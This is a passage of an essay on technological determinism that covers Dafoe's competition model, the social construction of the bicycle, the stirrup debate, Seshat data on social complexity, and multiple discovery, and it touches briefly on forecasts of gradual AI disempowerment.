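A bigger problem with using Dafoe's theory, or Lenski's, to support Response is that the winning advantage may be an institution rather than a technology. In 1793, revolutionary France raised enormous armies by conscription, with muskets and cannon much like those of its enemies. After its defeat in 1806, Prussia reformed its army and eventually adopted universal service too. So Dafoe's mechanism is a reason to think that competition drives social evolution, but not yet a reason to think that technology does.

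### How long selection takes

A small model shows how much depends on the size of the advantage. It is an illustration and doesn't come from Dafoe. Suppose that all societies grow at some common rate, and that those with a certain technology grow faster by a fraction *s* each year. Let *p* be the share of societies that have adopted it, counting each by its size. The common rate cancels out when we divide adopters by non-adopters, so the odds of adoption, *p*/(1 − *p*), depend only on *s* and the time *t*:

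odds after *t* years = odds at the start × e^(*st*)

The odds are 1/99 at 1% adoption and 99 at 99% adoption, so they have to grow by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, so the time required is 9.19/*s*, or about 920 years if *s* is 1% and 92 years if it is 10%.

With the smaller advantage, only about 7% of societies would have adopted the technology after two centuries, so a historian writing then could reasonably say that nearly all of them had rejected it.

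The model assumes that rivalry persists, that the advantage lasts, and that no world authority intervenes. If the 1% advantage disappears after fifty years because the others find a substitute, adoption rises only from 1% to about 1.6% before it stops. An authority that could reduce adopters' yearly growth rate by *c* would change the exponent to (*s* − *c*)*t*, and adoption would fall if *c* were greater than *s*. The model also leaves out imitation, which can spread a technology much faster than differences in growth can. Japan changed within a generation without first losing most of its population to better-armed neighbours.

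If a technology harms adopters and non-adopters equally, for instance by polluting shared air, it lowers both groups' growth rates by the same amount and leaves *s* unchanged. The technology then spreads as fast as it would without the harm, though everyone may end up worse off than if nobody had adopted it.

### Who decided what a bicycle was?

Supporters of the *social construction of technology* hold that social groups, not technical logic alone, determine what a technology becomes. As Klein and Kleinman explain the central idea in *The Social Construction of Technology*, the technical facts leave several designs open, so the design people end up with could have been different.

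The standard example is the bicycle. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, begin by asking which groups attached a meaning to it. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s and 1880s appealed to what one writer called "young men of means and nerve", who rode it for sport. Women were not supposed to ride it, though they could ride tricycles. In 1885, a magazine told a young lady that cycling was not in itself sinful and might be excusable if it was her only way to get to church.

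Pinch and Bijker then list each group's problems with the machine and the possible solutions. Racers wanted speed and others wanted safety. Women had trouble riding a high wheel in a skirt, which a lower bicycle would solve, but so would a change in attitudes to women in trousers. The safety bicycle, with its low wheels and rear chain drive, is therefore hard to date to a single invention. Pinch and Bijker describe a process that lasted from 1879 to 1898. At the start, the relevant groups saw a range of machines, and by the end everyone took the diamond frame and air tyres for granted.

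*The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes, summarises the history of the air tyre. John Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it, because it was ugly and impractical, and sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration anyway. They changed their minds when the tyre turned out to be faster, so it succeeded by solving a problem Dunlop had not been trying to solve.

Constructivists take this to show that people redefined what the tyre was for. A determinist can accept that and still point out that the tyre's speed wasn't open to negotiation. Racers chose speed as their standard, but which tyre was fastest depended on how rubber and air behaved on a rough track. Small-scale competition then made the other racers switch.

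The example also concerns the shape of an artefact, whereas Response concerns the shape of societies. One could accept everything Pinch and Bijker say about tyres and still think that cheap personal transport was going to change where people lived and whom they married. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* instead criticises their approach for separating a technology's development from its wider social context and saying too little about the groups that are supposed to explain that context.

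### Consequences and momentum

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, made a related criticism of constructivists in 1993. He thought they explained how technologies arise but neglected how those technologies then affect people. He also thought they tended to overlook people who had no say in a design, because they studied the groups that did.

Winner was an unusual determinist. His *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) argued that designs can favour some people over others, whether or not anyone intends it. One of its examples is a mechanical tomato harvester developed by researchers at the University of California. It cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had been lost. Winner thought the harvester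 favoured large growers because the research behind it had long served them, not because anyone had plotted it.

The harvester is evidence for both sides. A university could have spent its money on something that suited small farms, so choice mattered a great deal before the machine came into use. It mattered very little afterwards, because small growers had to compete with neighbours whose costs were lower, and most of them left the business.

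The historian Thomas Hughes explained this change over time with a theory he called *technological momentum*. His essay on it appears in the volume Smith co-edited, which also reprints Heilbroner's article. Hughes studied large systems such as electricity networks, which include power stations and cables but also companies, engineers, laws and investors. He thought society shapes a young system more than the system shapes society, and that the balance shifts as the system grows, because more people's money, skills or jobs depend on it.

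One of his cases is the German chemical company BASF, which had learned before the First World War to make ammonia from hydrogen at high pressure. After the war it had underused engineers and equipment, so it used them to make methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol cost much more than imported fuel. By December 1933 BASF was part of IG Farben, which signed a contract that month with Hitler's government guaranteeing a price for the petrol. The company had invested too much in high-pressure plants to give them up easily, though nothing in the chemistry required the contract.

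Momentum explains how a technology can become difficult to stop even if no inner logic drives it, and why arbitrary choices last. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) gives the example of railway gauges. Britain settled a fight between rival gauges by an Act of Parliament in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one of them become the standard. Neither outcome follows from the physics of trains. But Hughes's theory is less useful for predicting which young systems will gain momentum, since people usually recognise that a system has momentum because nobody managed to stop it.

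### The stirrup

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the historian Lynn White (no relation to the anthropologist Leslie White) famously argued that the stirrup reshaped a whole society. A rider without stirrups who charges with a lance under his arm risks falling off when it hits. Stirrups and a good saddle keep him on the horse, so the animal's full weight goes into the blow. According to White, the stirrup reached the Franks in the early eighth century, and their ruler Charles Martel saw its military value. Armoured horsemen were expensive, so Martel seized Church land and gave it to followers who agreed to fight on horseback. In White's account, this produced the feudal nobility.

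Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked White's argument in a 1963 review, *Technical Determinism: The Stirrup and the Plough*. They thought he had built a long chain of deductions on scanty evidence. It is hard to show that many Frankish horsemen had stirrups under Martel, or that those who did charged with the lance held firmly under the arm. Pictures of this technique become common only around 1100, more than three centuries after Martel died.

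Comparison with other societies is at least as damaging. Byzantine cavalry used stirrups by about 600, and the Chinese had them earlier, but neither society became feudal in the Frankish way. White himself held that the Anglo-Saxons had stirrups before 1066 but did not fight from horseback as the Normans did. If so, a society can have a device for generations without the supposed effect.

Military-economic adaptationism predicts that if stirrups make cavalry better, they should spread among societies that fight on horseback. They did spread, across most of Eurasia in a few centuries. But the theory gives no reason to expect these societies to support their horsemen in the same way. Rulers could raise cavalry by granting horsemen land, as the Franks did, or by collecting taxes and paying wages, and steppe herders already had horses. The stirrup is therefore fairly good evidence that competition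 spreads useful artefacts, but poor evidence that it makes the societies that use them alike.

White seems to have been more cautious than his stirrup example suggests, since he wrote in the same book that a new device "merely opens a door" and does not force anyone to go through it. Heilbroner's factory leaves its users less choice than the stirrup did, because nobody has found a way to run a steam-powered factory without fixed working hours.

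### What if people resist?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, extends the same dispute to forecasts about artificial intelligence. He examines two scenarios in which disaster comes gradually. In one, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. In the other, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace them. Jedlička considers both scenarios technologically deterministic because they include feedback that worsens the problem but none that would limit it.

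He lists social mechanisms he thinks they leave out or treat too briefly. People respond to what they believe about a technology and organise for and against it. Early choices become hard to reverse. Countries with different institutions adopt at different speeds. Individuals may become attached to AI companions, or rebel when they feel a machine is limiting their freedom. He also introduces the *social singularity*, a break in social life that people cause because they expect superintelligence. Since this break could happen before any such machine exists, expecting superintelligence might prevent it from being built.

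Jedlička is right that a scenario without serious opposition is incomplete. But to stop Dafoe's mechanism, opposition must either remove the advantage of adopting a technology or succeed in all the competing countries at once. The differences between countries that Jedlička describes may even help the mechanism, because variation is its first step. If Europe adopts AI more slowly than the United States and China, the strength of the mechanism depends on how much Europe loses as a result.

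His historical examples also support different conclusions. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, did not stop mechanisation. The farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 had more success, and in many districts farmers went without the machines for years. Labour was cheap there in winter, so threshing by machine saved farmers little, which means *s* was small in the model's terms. Jedlička acknowledges that someone still has to specify when each of his mechanisms becomes decisive, and the size of the advantage would be a sensible place to start.

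### Can both sides be right?

Dafoe thinks determinist and constructivist findings may each be valid under particular conditions, the most important of which is the scale of analysis. Up close, researchers see committees, patents and disputes about clothing. Over centuries and continents, many of these differences cancel out or disappear through competition, and the constraints become easier to see. The historian Thomas Misa had already noticed in 1988 that scholars who study whole economies tend to be determinists, while those who study single workplaces tend not to be.

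Hughes's history of electricity fits this well. Before the First World War, London had about 65 electricity companies and public utilities, which supplied current at ten different frequencies, largely because local authorities guarded their independence. Chicago had one dominant company. Anyone comparing the two cities in 1913 would have concluded that politics determined the system. But Britain began building a national grid in the late 1920s because the old arrangement was too expensive to keep indefinitely.

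Still, scale is not quite the right variable, because selection also depends on how large an advantage a technology offers. American grids run at 60 cycles per second and European ones at 50, a difference that began with the choices of a few firms but spans continents and has lasted more than a century. It survives because neither frequency offers much of an advantage. In the adoption model, too, time matters only through its product with the advantage, *st*. While *st* is well below 1, selection has hardly begun and people's choices explain most of what we see. When *st* reaches about 9, selection has nearly finished. Read this way, Dafoe's reply not only divides the cases between the two sides but also implies what they would have to measure.

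The argument from military competition leaves open whether people could end the competition. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945, and for most of that period each had to match the other's weapons. They no longer do, because they changed their relations by treaty. A determinist can reply that both countries still arm against rivals elsewhere and that such settlements are rare. That may well be true, but it is a claim about politics. If rivalry gives technology its power over societies, the explanation is not purely technological by Bimber's standard.

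Dafoe also places his mechanism within a wider theory, *sociotechnical selectionism*, in which different environments select among combinations of technologies and social arrangements. Armies and markets do the selecting in his version, while groups of users do it in the bicycle story. The theory helps compare the two, but because it can explain both the choices of racing cyclists and the fall of the shogun, it rules out very little until someone specifies which selector will prevail.

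For growth differences alone to take a technology from 1% of societies to 99% in ten years, *s* would have to be about 0.92, meaning that adopters would more than double relative to non-adopters each year. Anyone who expects competition to force nearly every country to adopt advanced AI within ten years must therefore rely mainly on imitation, which depends on what governments believe they will lose by waiting.

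## What does the historical record show about why societies grew complex?

Peter Turchin, Harvey Whitehouse and Pieter François founded Seshat: Global History Databank in 2011. It is the most ambitious collection of data for testing whether societies change in response to their technology. Turchin used to study animal populations, and he uses some of that field's statistical methods in his work on history. His main subject is *social complexity*, which combines measures of a society's population, territory, layers of government, infrastructure and record-keeping.

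### Turning history into numbers

Seshat's researchers chose 35 areas of roughly 100 by 100 kilometres, such as Upper Egypt, the Paris Basin and the Big Island of Hawaii, from ten regions of the world. Each region has an area where complex societies arose early, one where they arose late, and one in between. For every century, the researchers identify the independent political unit, or *polity*, that held each area and describe it with the help of historians and archaeologists. A polity can be a single village or the whole Roman Empire.

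Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, such as whether the polity had full-time bureaucrats. The answer is no if chiefs ran the administration along with everything else, or if the officials were also priests. The databank keeps both opinions when experts disagree, and the whole range when they can only say, for example, that a population was between 1,000 and 2,000.

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) used records of 373 societies between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE to measure complexity in three ways. *Scale* combines population, territory and the size of the largest settlement. It is logarithmic, so 3 means a polity of about 1,000 people and 6 means about a million. *Hierarchy* is the average number of levels in the army, the administration and the pattern of settlements. *Governance* counts how many of eleven specialised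 institutions a society had, including professional soldiers, full-time judges and a legal code.

### Seventeen possible causes

The researchers then looked for predictors of these measures among 17 variables, each standing for a theory of why states grew.

| Kind of theory | Predictors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Yield per hectare; years since farming became common | In the best model for all three measures |
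| States meet shared needs | Public works, irrigation, largest settlement, markets, money, writing and records | Weak or no effect |
| Size forces reorganisation | Population, territory | No effect |
| Conflict within societies | Social classes, levels of hierarchy, cereal crops | Weak or no effect |
| Religion | Moralising gods, human sacrifice | Weak or no effect |
| Conflict between societies | Range of military technology; iron and cavalry | In the best model for all three measures |

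Large states tend to have better weapons, but either could have produced the other. The researchers therefore used a *lagged regression*, which relies on the fact that a cause comes before its effect. Roughly, they asked whether an area's weapons in 500 BCE help predict its scale in 400 BCE when we already know its scale in 500 BCE. If they do, and earlier scale doesn't help predict later weapons, the influence probably runs from weapons to scale. The method can still mislead if some hidden factor affects weapons first and scale later, just as a drop in air pressure moves a barometer before a storm arrives.

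Including or excluding each of the 17 predictors gives 2¹⁷, or 131,072, possible models. Turchin and colleagues compared them using the Akaike information criterion, a score that improves when a model fits the data better and worsens with each extra coefficient. A gap of more than 10 points normally means the weaker model has almost no support. Models that combined agriculture with states' role in meeting shared needs scored between 23 and 63 points worse than the best ones.

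The best model of scale, with rounded coefficients, is:

Scale next century = −0.24 + 1.2 × Scale − 0.04 × Scale² + 0.10 × Yield + 0.00002 × Years of farming + 0.16 × IronCav + chance

*IronCav* is 0 for a society with neither iron nor cavalry and 2 for one with both, so acquiring both adds 0.32 to scale within a century, roughly doubling the population. An extra tonne of grain per hectare adds 0.10, or about 26% more people, and another thousand years of farming adds 0.02, or about 5% more.

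These effects build up until the negative Scale² term stops the growth. Suppose people have farmed an area for 3,000 years and harvest one tonne per hectare. The equation settles at a scale of about 4.6 (some 36,000 people) without iron or cavalry, and at 6.0 (a million people) with both. About two thirds of the rise happens in the first four centuries. This fits the pattern that Turchin and colleagues describe, in which the largest Eurasian empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did.

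The best models account for about 90% of the variation in complexity, but much of that is because a large state is usually still large a century later. Without the terms for past complexity, they account for 58% to 71%. Iron and cavalry have a very clear effect on all three measures, but the effect of farm yields on scale only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is weak evidence after a search through so many combinations. The broader measure of military technology has no statistically significant effect on scale.

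### Weapons or war?

Turchin and colleagues included military technology mainly as a proxy for the intensity of war, rather than to test a theory about technology. They reasoned that people seldom pay for walls and armour unless somebody threatens them. They had tried to record the harm done by wars directly, but found too little information. Where the records were good enough, military technology and recorded harm had a correlation of over 0.9.

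This makes the result ambiguous. Suppose raiders threaten a group of villages, which respond by building walls and uniting under one ruler. The walls would predict the growth of the state, but the raids would have caused both. If the raids began because the raiders had learned to ride, however, a technology would still have started the process.

The history of cavalry supports the second story. Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas developed mounted warfare, and it later spread to empires such as China, which had great trouble getting enough horses. The size of those empires can't explain where cavalry came from. In a later case, the Spaniards brought horses to the Americas, and by the eighteenth century the Comanches had used them to dominate the southern Great Plains.

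Another reason to give technology some of the credit is that war was common throughout the period, so war alone can't explain why states grew in some centuries and not in others. Turchin and colleagues report that after iron and cavalry had spread, the largest empires stayed at around 3 million square kilometres for nearly two millennia (the Mongol Empire was a very large exception). The next general rise followed gunpowder. But stirrups and heavy cavalry had improved warfare in between without a similar rise, so only some advances had this effect, and nobody has given a rule for predicting which ones will.

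Turchin has long favoured war as the explanation. The Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, where he works, says his book *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025) gives extensive support to *cultural multilevel selection*, the theory that competition between societies pushed them to grow and to develop institutions for cooperating. This is close to Dafoe's mechanism, in which technology raises the stakes of competition.

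But more complex societies did not necessarily fight more brutally. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, compared 73 societies and found little or no relationship between their complexity and how indiscriminately they killed wartime enemies. This doesn't refute Turchin's theory, because a war can destroy a state while sparing most of its people. But it suggests that "intensity of war" covers several things that don't necessarily increase together.

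The result supports a role for two kinds of technology, not for technology in general. Roads, canals and irrigation works are artefacts even in the narrow sense, but they did not predict later growth.

### Where the losers could go

The American anthropologist Robert Carneiro offered the main rival explanation in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970). He agreed that war built states but thought geography determined where it did so.

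Carneiro compared the Amazon basin with the coast of Peru. In most of the Amazon, a village that lost a war could move away and clear new land, so war scattered people and left their villages independent. Peru's coastal farmers lived in narrow valleys, with desert on either side, mountains behind them and the sea in front. Once a valley was full, the losers of a war had nowhere else to farm. They stayed and paid tribute, and villages became chiefdoms, then kingdoms and eventually parts of an empire. Carneiro called this confinement *circumscription*. He added that other villages could also block the way out, and that people might stay because they didn't want to leave unusually good land.

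Farming matters in this account because it makes land worth keeping. But both the Amazon and Peru had farmers, so the account attributes the difference between them to geography. Turchin and colleagues' explanation outperformed many others, but they did not test this one directly, because none of their 17 predictors measures how easily people could leave.

The sea had enclosed Hawaii's people for centuries, but the islands were still divided among several chiefdoms when James Cook arrived in 1778. Soon afterwards, Kamehameha, a ruler on the Big Island, obtained Western guns, and by 1810 he ruled the whole archipelago. Circumscription may explain why the losers submitted, but the guns better explain why the islands were unified when they were.

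The theory of military technology has a harder time explaining the Incas, who built an enormous empire without iron or cavalry. Turchin and colleagues point to the llama, which could carry supplies. The historian Walter Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, replies that llamas do little to explain an empire so large and varied. Carneiro at least designed his theory with Peru in mind, but mountains that trap the losers should also slow a conqueror.

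### Where better weapons came from

*Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) used the same 35 areas to test whether states produced their own advances in weaponry, which would make technology partly a result of social complexity. The study recorded which of 46 military technologies each polity used, including kinds of metal, projectile, armour, fortification and transport animal, and combined them into one score.

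Apart from an area's own earlier score, iron and cavalry had the largest effect. World population came next, followed by the scores of polities with related languages and by closeness to the Silk Roads, the trade routes across Eurasia. Farm yields had a smaller and less reliable effect. A polity's own population, territory, institutions and infrastructure had no detectable effect. Arabia, for example, had no large states in the early first millennium CE, but it adopted much of the range of weapons used in Eurasia around 300 CE, as its trade with the Roman and Persian empires grew.

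Areas sometimes lost technologies, but technology generally advanced. As a determinist would expect, this trend was largely independent of what any one government was like; for example, a ruler could do little about the arrival of iron.

Still, world population and trade routes are facts about societies too, so societies may have shaped military technology collectively even if no single state did. World population is also a weak test because it is the same for all 35 areas at any given date. Its coefficient could reflect anything that increased worldwide over the same millennia.

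### Size first, then writing

The 2022 results suggest that writing and records did little to make states grow. In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) give them a larger role, based on Seshat scores for nine characteristics of 285 polities. Turchin's team had already shown that polities that score high on one characteristic tend to score high on the others, so a single combined score captures about 77% of the variation. Scheidel reports a similar figure, 79%, for a later set of 536 polities.

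Shin and colleagues examined part of what remained using a second score, which shows whether a polity is further ahead in population and territory or in writing, texts and money. As overall complexity rises, polities first grow mainly in size. At a point that Shin and colleagues call the *Scale Threshold*, writing and money begin to develop faster than size. Beyond a later *Information Threshold*, growth in size is again faster.

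Japan's Kansai region illustrates the later change. Around 400 CE it was just below the Information Threshold, and its rulers were extending their interests into Korea. By 600 it had a palace, a national treasury and a Chinese-style script and fiscal system, and its dominant clan controlled much more land. Rulers plausibly needed records to hold larger territories together. If so, social growth led to writing, which was then needed for further growth.

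This may be compatible with the 2022 regression. If writing matters mainly for medium-sized polities, its effect could disappear in an average over villages and empires. But Shin and colleagues relied largely on inspecting graphs, and Seshat's questions about information suit premodern societies. A polity that has every kind of text on the list can't score any higher, so the apparent slowdown in information after the later threshold may be partly an artifact of the questionnaire.

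Most of the American societies in the sample never crossed the Scale Threshold. Shin and colleagues suspect that a lack of large pack and riding animals kept these societies small, so they had less need for writing. However, the sample left out Teotihuacan and the Aztecs, as well as the Maya, who had a full writing system.

### Gains and losses

Societies can also become less complex. The Hittite Empire and other Bronze Age states collapsed around 1200 BCE, and the largest polities in the period that followed were smaller. Shin and colleagues suggest that some societies collapse because they outgrow their ability to handle information, though they think the Seshat database is still too small to test this.

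*The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* (Currie, Campenni and colleagues, 2021) discusses whether the long-run increase in social complexity could have happened by chance. If societies start as villages and then gain or lose levels of government at random, the most complex society will tend to become more complex over time, because no society can fall below the simplest level. This is a *passive trend*, and simple societies should remain common. In a *driven trend*, something favours complexity everywhere, so the typical society becomes more complex too.

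Seshat's records look more like a driven trend, because the most common size of polity rose over the millennia and the smallest polities became rarer. Currie and his collaborators used language family trees to reconstruct earlier societies in Island Southeast Asia and the Pacific. Hierarchies there grew one level at a time and sometimes shrank, but gains were more common than losses.

However, Seshat records data by place, so when an empire annexes a valley of small chiefdoms, the valley's scores jump to the empire's even though nobody in the valley has invented an institution. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026), which uses Seshat data without filling in missing values, likewise treats a place as one continuous series even when a different polity takes over. Some of the recorded gains in complexity therefore come from conquest.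 This fits Lenski's picture of selection among societies, but it makes the trend weaker evidence of how a society would develop on its own.

### Missing records

Seshat's most serious embarrassment was a 2019 paper in *Nature*, in which Whitehouse and colleagues reported that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared after societies had become complex, so it could not have caused the growth. But for more than half of the records, nobody knew whether people had held such beliefs, and the researchers had entered "absent". Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the conclusion depended on this choice. Small societies without writing leave few traces of their beliefs, so belief in these gods will seem to begin only once people write about it.

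Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the article in 2021. The Seshat team then revised its data and methods and reached the same conclusion. Moralising gods did not predict growth in the 2022 test either. These later results are better supported than the original, but they still come from the project that made the mistake.

For the 2022 test, Turchin and colleagues estimated missing values of the predictors from a polity's other characteristics and added random error, producing 20 versions of the data. They did not fill gaps in the measures of complexity they wanted to explain. For weapons, though, they again recorded "absent" wherever they had no evidence of use. Large, literate states leave more evidence, so this rule probably makes small societies look worse armed by comparison. The bias should be smaller than it was for gods, because spearheads and walls survive longer than evidence of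 beliefs. It also matters less for iron and cavalry, because the researchers took those data from separate maps of their spread.

Other researchers have done little to check these results with different data. Scheidel found, with regret, that academic historians hardly ever cite Turchin's work. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative and theoretical work on history, lists eight quantitative studies of social complexity, and six of them use Seshat. A mistake that runs through that databank could therefore affect most of the field's results.

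### Neighbours are not separate experiments

Societies copy, conquer and descend from one another, so Seshat's 35 areas do not provide 35 independent tests. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem because Francis Galton raised it in the 1880s. In 500 BCE, for instance, the Persian Empire ruled three of the areas: Upper Egypt, southern Mesopotamia and Sogdiana in Central Asia.

Turchin and colleagues added terms for nearby societies and for related languages. They also left out each of the ten world regions in turn and predicted its complexity well from the other nine. These checks partly answer the objection, but iron and cavalry spread across Eurasia in connected waves, mostly in the first millennium BCE, and something else that travelled the same routes could have caused some of the growth. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge the risk of hidden causes, and they could not separate the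 effect of iron from that of cavalry.

### Stages, and cities without kings

Other critics object to the idea of a scale of complexity. In 1962 the anthropologist Elman Service sorted societies into bands, tribes, chiefdoms and states. According to *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity*, critics have complained ever since that this puts an enormous variety of societies into only four classes. The archaeologist Norman Yoffee argued in *Myths of the Archaic State* (2005) that the chiefdoms anthropologists have studied were often alternatives to the state rather than steps towards it. He also rejected the usual picture of early states as all-powerful, since kings in Mesopotamia shared power with temples, local assemblies and kin groups.

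Seshat avoids some of these problems because it measures characteristics separately and does not require a polity to pass through named stages. A combined score can still hide differences that mattered to Yoffee, since two polities may have the same number of officials but quite different limits on what a king can do. The results of Shin and colleagues partly support him, because societies took noticeably different paths between their two thresholds and became more alike only later.

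In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that people often chose their political arrangements deliberately, and that farming and cities did not force them to accept rulers. In Ukraine, farmers of the fourth millennium BCE built settlements with room for thousands of people, but archaeologists have found no palaces or royal tombs there. On the North American plains, some peoples gave a police force wide powers during the bison hunt and withdrew them when the season ended.

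None of Seshat's 35 areas is in Ukraine, and *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (2022) notes that the sample leans towards relatively complex, settled societies. Turchin and colleagues want to add more hunting and fishing societies, including those of the Pacific Northwest. They think foragers could develop hierarchies too, but that their societies could not grow nearly as large without farming.

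The two sides disagree less about farming than it seems. Turchin and colleagues looked at 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BCE. The usual delay between farming and a state of at least 100,000 square kilometres was about two thousand years, and 23% of the regions still had no such state by 1500 CE. So people could farm for a long time without living under kings. Graeber and Wengrow's examples are good evidence against the idea that farming quickly forces hierarchy on everyone. They are much weaker evidence against selection, because they don't explain why large societies without rulers became so rare. Also, a society that left no palace may still have had a ruler, just as a society that left no texts about a god may still have believed in one.

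### After 1900

The 2022 data end in 1900, and few of them cover industrial societies. The method would not suit such societies well, because it tracks change in steps of a century. Between 1800 and 1900, Britain built its railways, extended the vote and set up a professional civil service. Comparing the two dates can't show which of these changes led to the others.

The link between better weapons and larger states has also weakened. Since 1945, the great powers have acquired nuclear weapons and missiles, but the European colonial empires have broken up, and United Nations membership has risen from 51 countries to 193. Governments became more elaborate during the same period, so military competition may still affect how states organise themselves even though it no longer makes them bigger. Nuclear weapons may have helped to stop states from growing by making conquest too dangerous.

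The finding least likely to apply today is that military technology developed regardless of the features of individual states. Turchin and colleagues point out that before modern times, stateless societies could make individual weapons and armour as easily as states could. But no village could have built an atomic bomb, which took the United States about $2 billion and more than 100,000 workers. Advanced AI likewise needs scarce chips and very large data centres, so we can learn little from the spread of iron swords about whether governments could stop AI development.

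## Are inventions bound to come, and in a fixed order?

Most of the societies that used iron and cavalry got them from other societies, so the spread of these technologies doesn't explain why anyone invents them. In their October 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues argue that inventors have little choice. They expect people to end up with "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone decides now. Their evidence is that inventors who have never heard of each other often make the same thing at about the same time, and that civilisations with no contact end up with similar technologies.

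The essay ends with an advertisement recruiting software engineers to Mechanize, its authors' automation company. This commercial interest is a good reason to check the essay's evidence, but it doesn't make the claims false.

### The tech tree

A *tech tree* is the network of dependencies among inventions. People had to learn to grind lenses, for example, before they could build a telescope. Étienne Fortier-Dubois is trying to put all major inventions and their connections on one timeline. In Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, he traces the term to a 1980 board game called *Civilization* and the 1991 computer game of the same name. Sid Meier, who designed the computer game, drew his tree after brief research and meant to replace it with a real one later.

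Dependencies between inventions rule out some orders but leave many others. Suppose there are ten inventions in metalworking, each of which needs the one before it, and ten in medicine that also form a chain. If neither chain depends on the other, people could make the twenty inventions in 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 different orders. Real technologies have more connections, which reduces the number, but only one order would be possible only if every invention in the whole sequence needed the one immediately before it.

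Some prerequisites also have substitutes. A digital computer needs switches, but Konrad Zuse used telephone relays for his in 1941, while British engineers used vacuum tubes for the codebreaking machine Colossus two years later. So a tech tree is good evidence about which inventions can't come yet, but not about which must come next. Barnett and colleagues rely on economic incentives to explain what comes next. But incentives differ between societies. Heilbroner noted that labour-saving machines have few buyers where labour is cheap.

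### The completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture says that people will obtain every important basic capability that possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease. It doesn't require inventions to come in any fixed order. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

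The conjecture is about capabilities, such as copying a text cheaply, rather than particular devices, such as the printing press. Bostrom accepts that funding one field instead of another can change which capabilities come first. He expects the neglected capabilities to arrive anyway, by an indirect route or because better instruments eventually make them easy. For example, an international project took 13 years and nearly $3 billion to sequence the first human genome, but a single laboratory can now sequence one in days for under $1,000.

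He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would achieve it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues. He also allows that the Industrial Revolution might have happened at another time and place, or not at all, and that people might obtain a capability without using it.

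The conjecture has no deadline, so a capability still missing in the year 3000 would not refute it. It supports the forecast of superintelligence only if superintelligence is possible, and even then it gives no reason to expect superintelligence this century.

### Several inventors at once

Barnett and colleagues give cases of *multiple discovery*, in which two or more people independently make the same invention or finding. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found the method smelters still use to make aluminium, which is to dissolve aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and pass a current through it. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent and Elisha Gray's lawyer gave notice of a very similar design. The patent office recorded Bell's filing as the fifth that day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth.

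In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by two or more people. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, describes how they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five people who had claims to inventing the steamboat. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, but that nobody can know them in advance.

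The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961 and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples. Many discoveries seem to have only one author, but he thought this was often because other researchers gave up when they read about the result. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts one of his examples, Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished when he died. Other people made them again. Many people also had the idea of multiples, and Merton (1963) noted that they included both Marxists and anti-Marxists.

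*Multiple Discovery* (2026) describes critics who object that this account does not explain *singletons*, the discoveries that only one person makes. Merton's reply about researchers who give up is plausible but hard to test, because one could say of any singleton that someone else would have made the discovery too.

The cases also show less than Barnett and colleagues need to show. Hall and Héroult didn't know of each other, but they had learned the same chemistry and could both use the new electric generators. Their coincidence is good evidence that aluminium did not depend on either man, but we can't infer from it whether a society without European chemistry would have produced aluminium at all.

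### How many inventions did nobody make?

A list of multiples leaves out every invention that people could have made but didn't. Some simple probability shows how much this matters.

Call an invention *ready* if it is technically possible and has a market, the two conditions Jason Crawford uses in Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*. Suppose that inventors find ready inventions independently and at random, and that each invention gets *m* finders on average. The number of finders then follows a *Poisson distribution*, in which the probability of exactly *k* finders is

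e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price used the same reasoning in 1963, when he imagined a thousand blindfolded men each reaching for one of a thousand apples. Some apples get several hands, but more than a third get none.

| Average finders per ready invention | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | Several people make it | Multiples as a share of inventions made |
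|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

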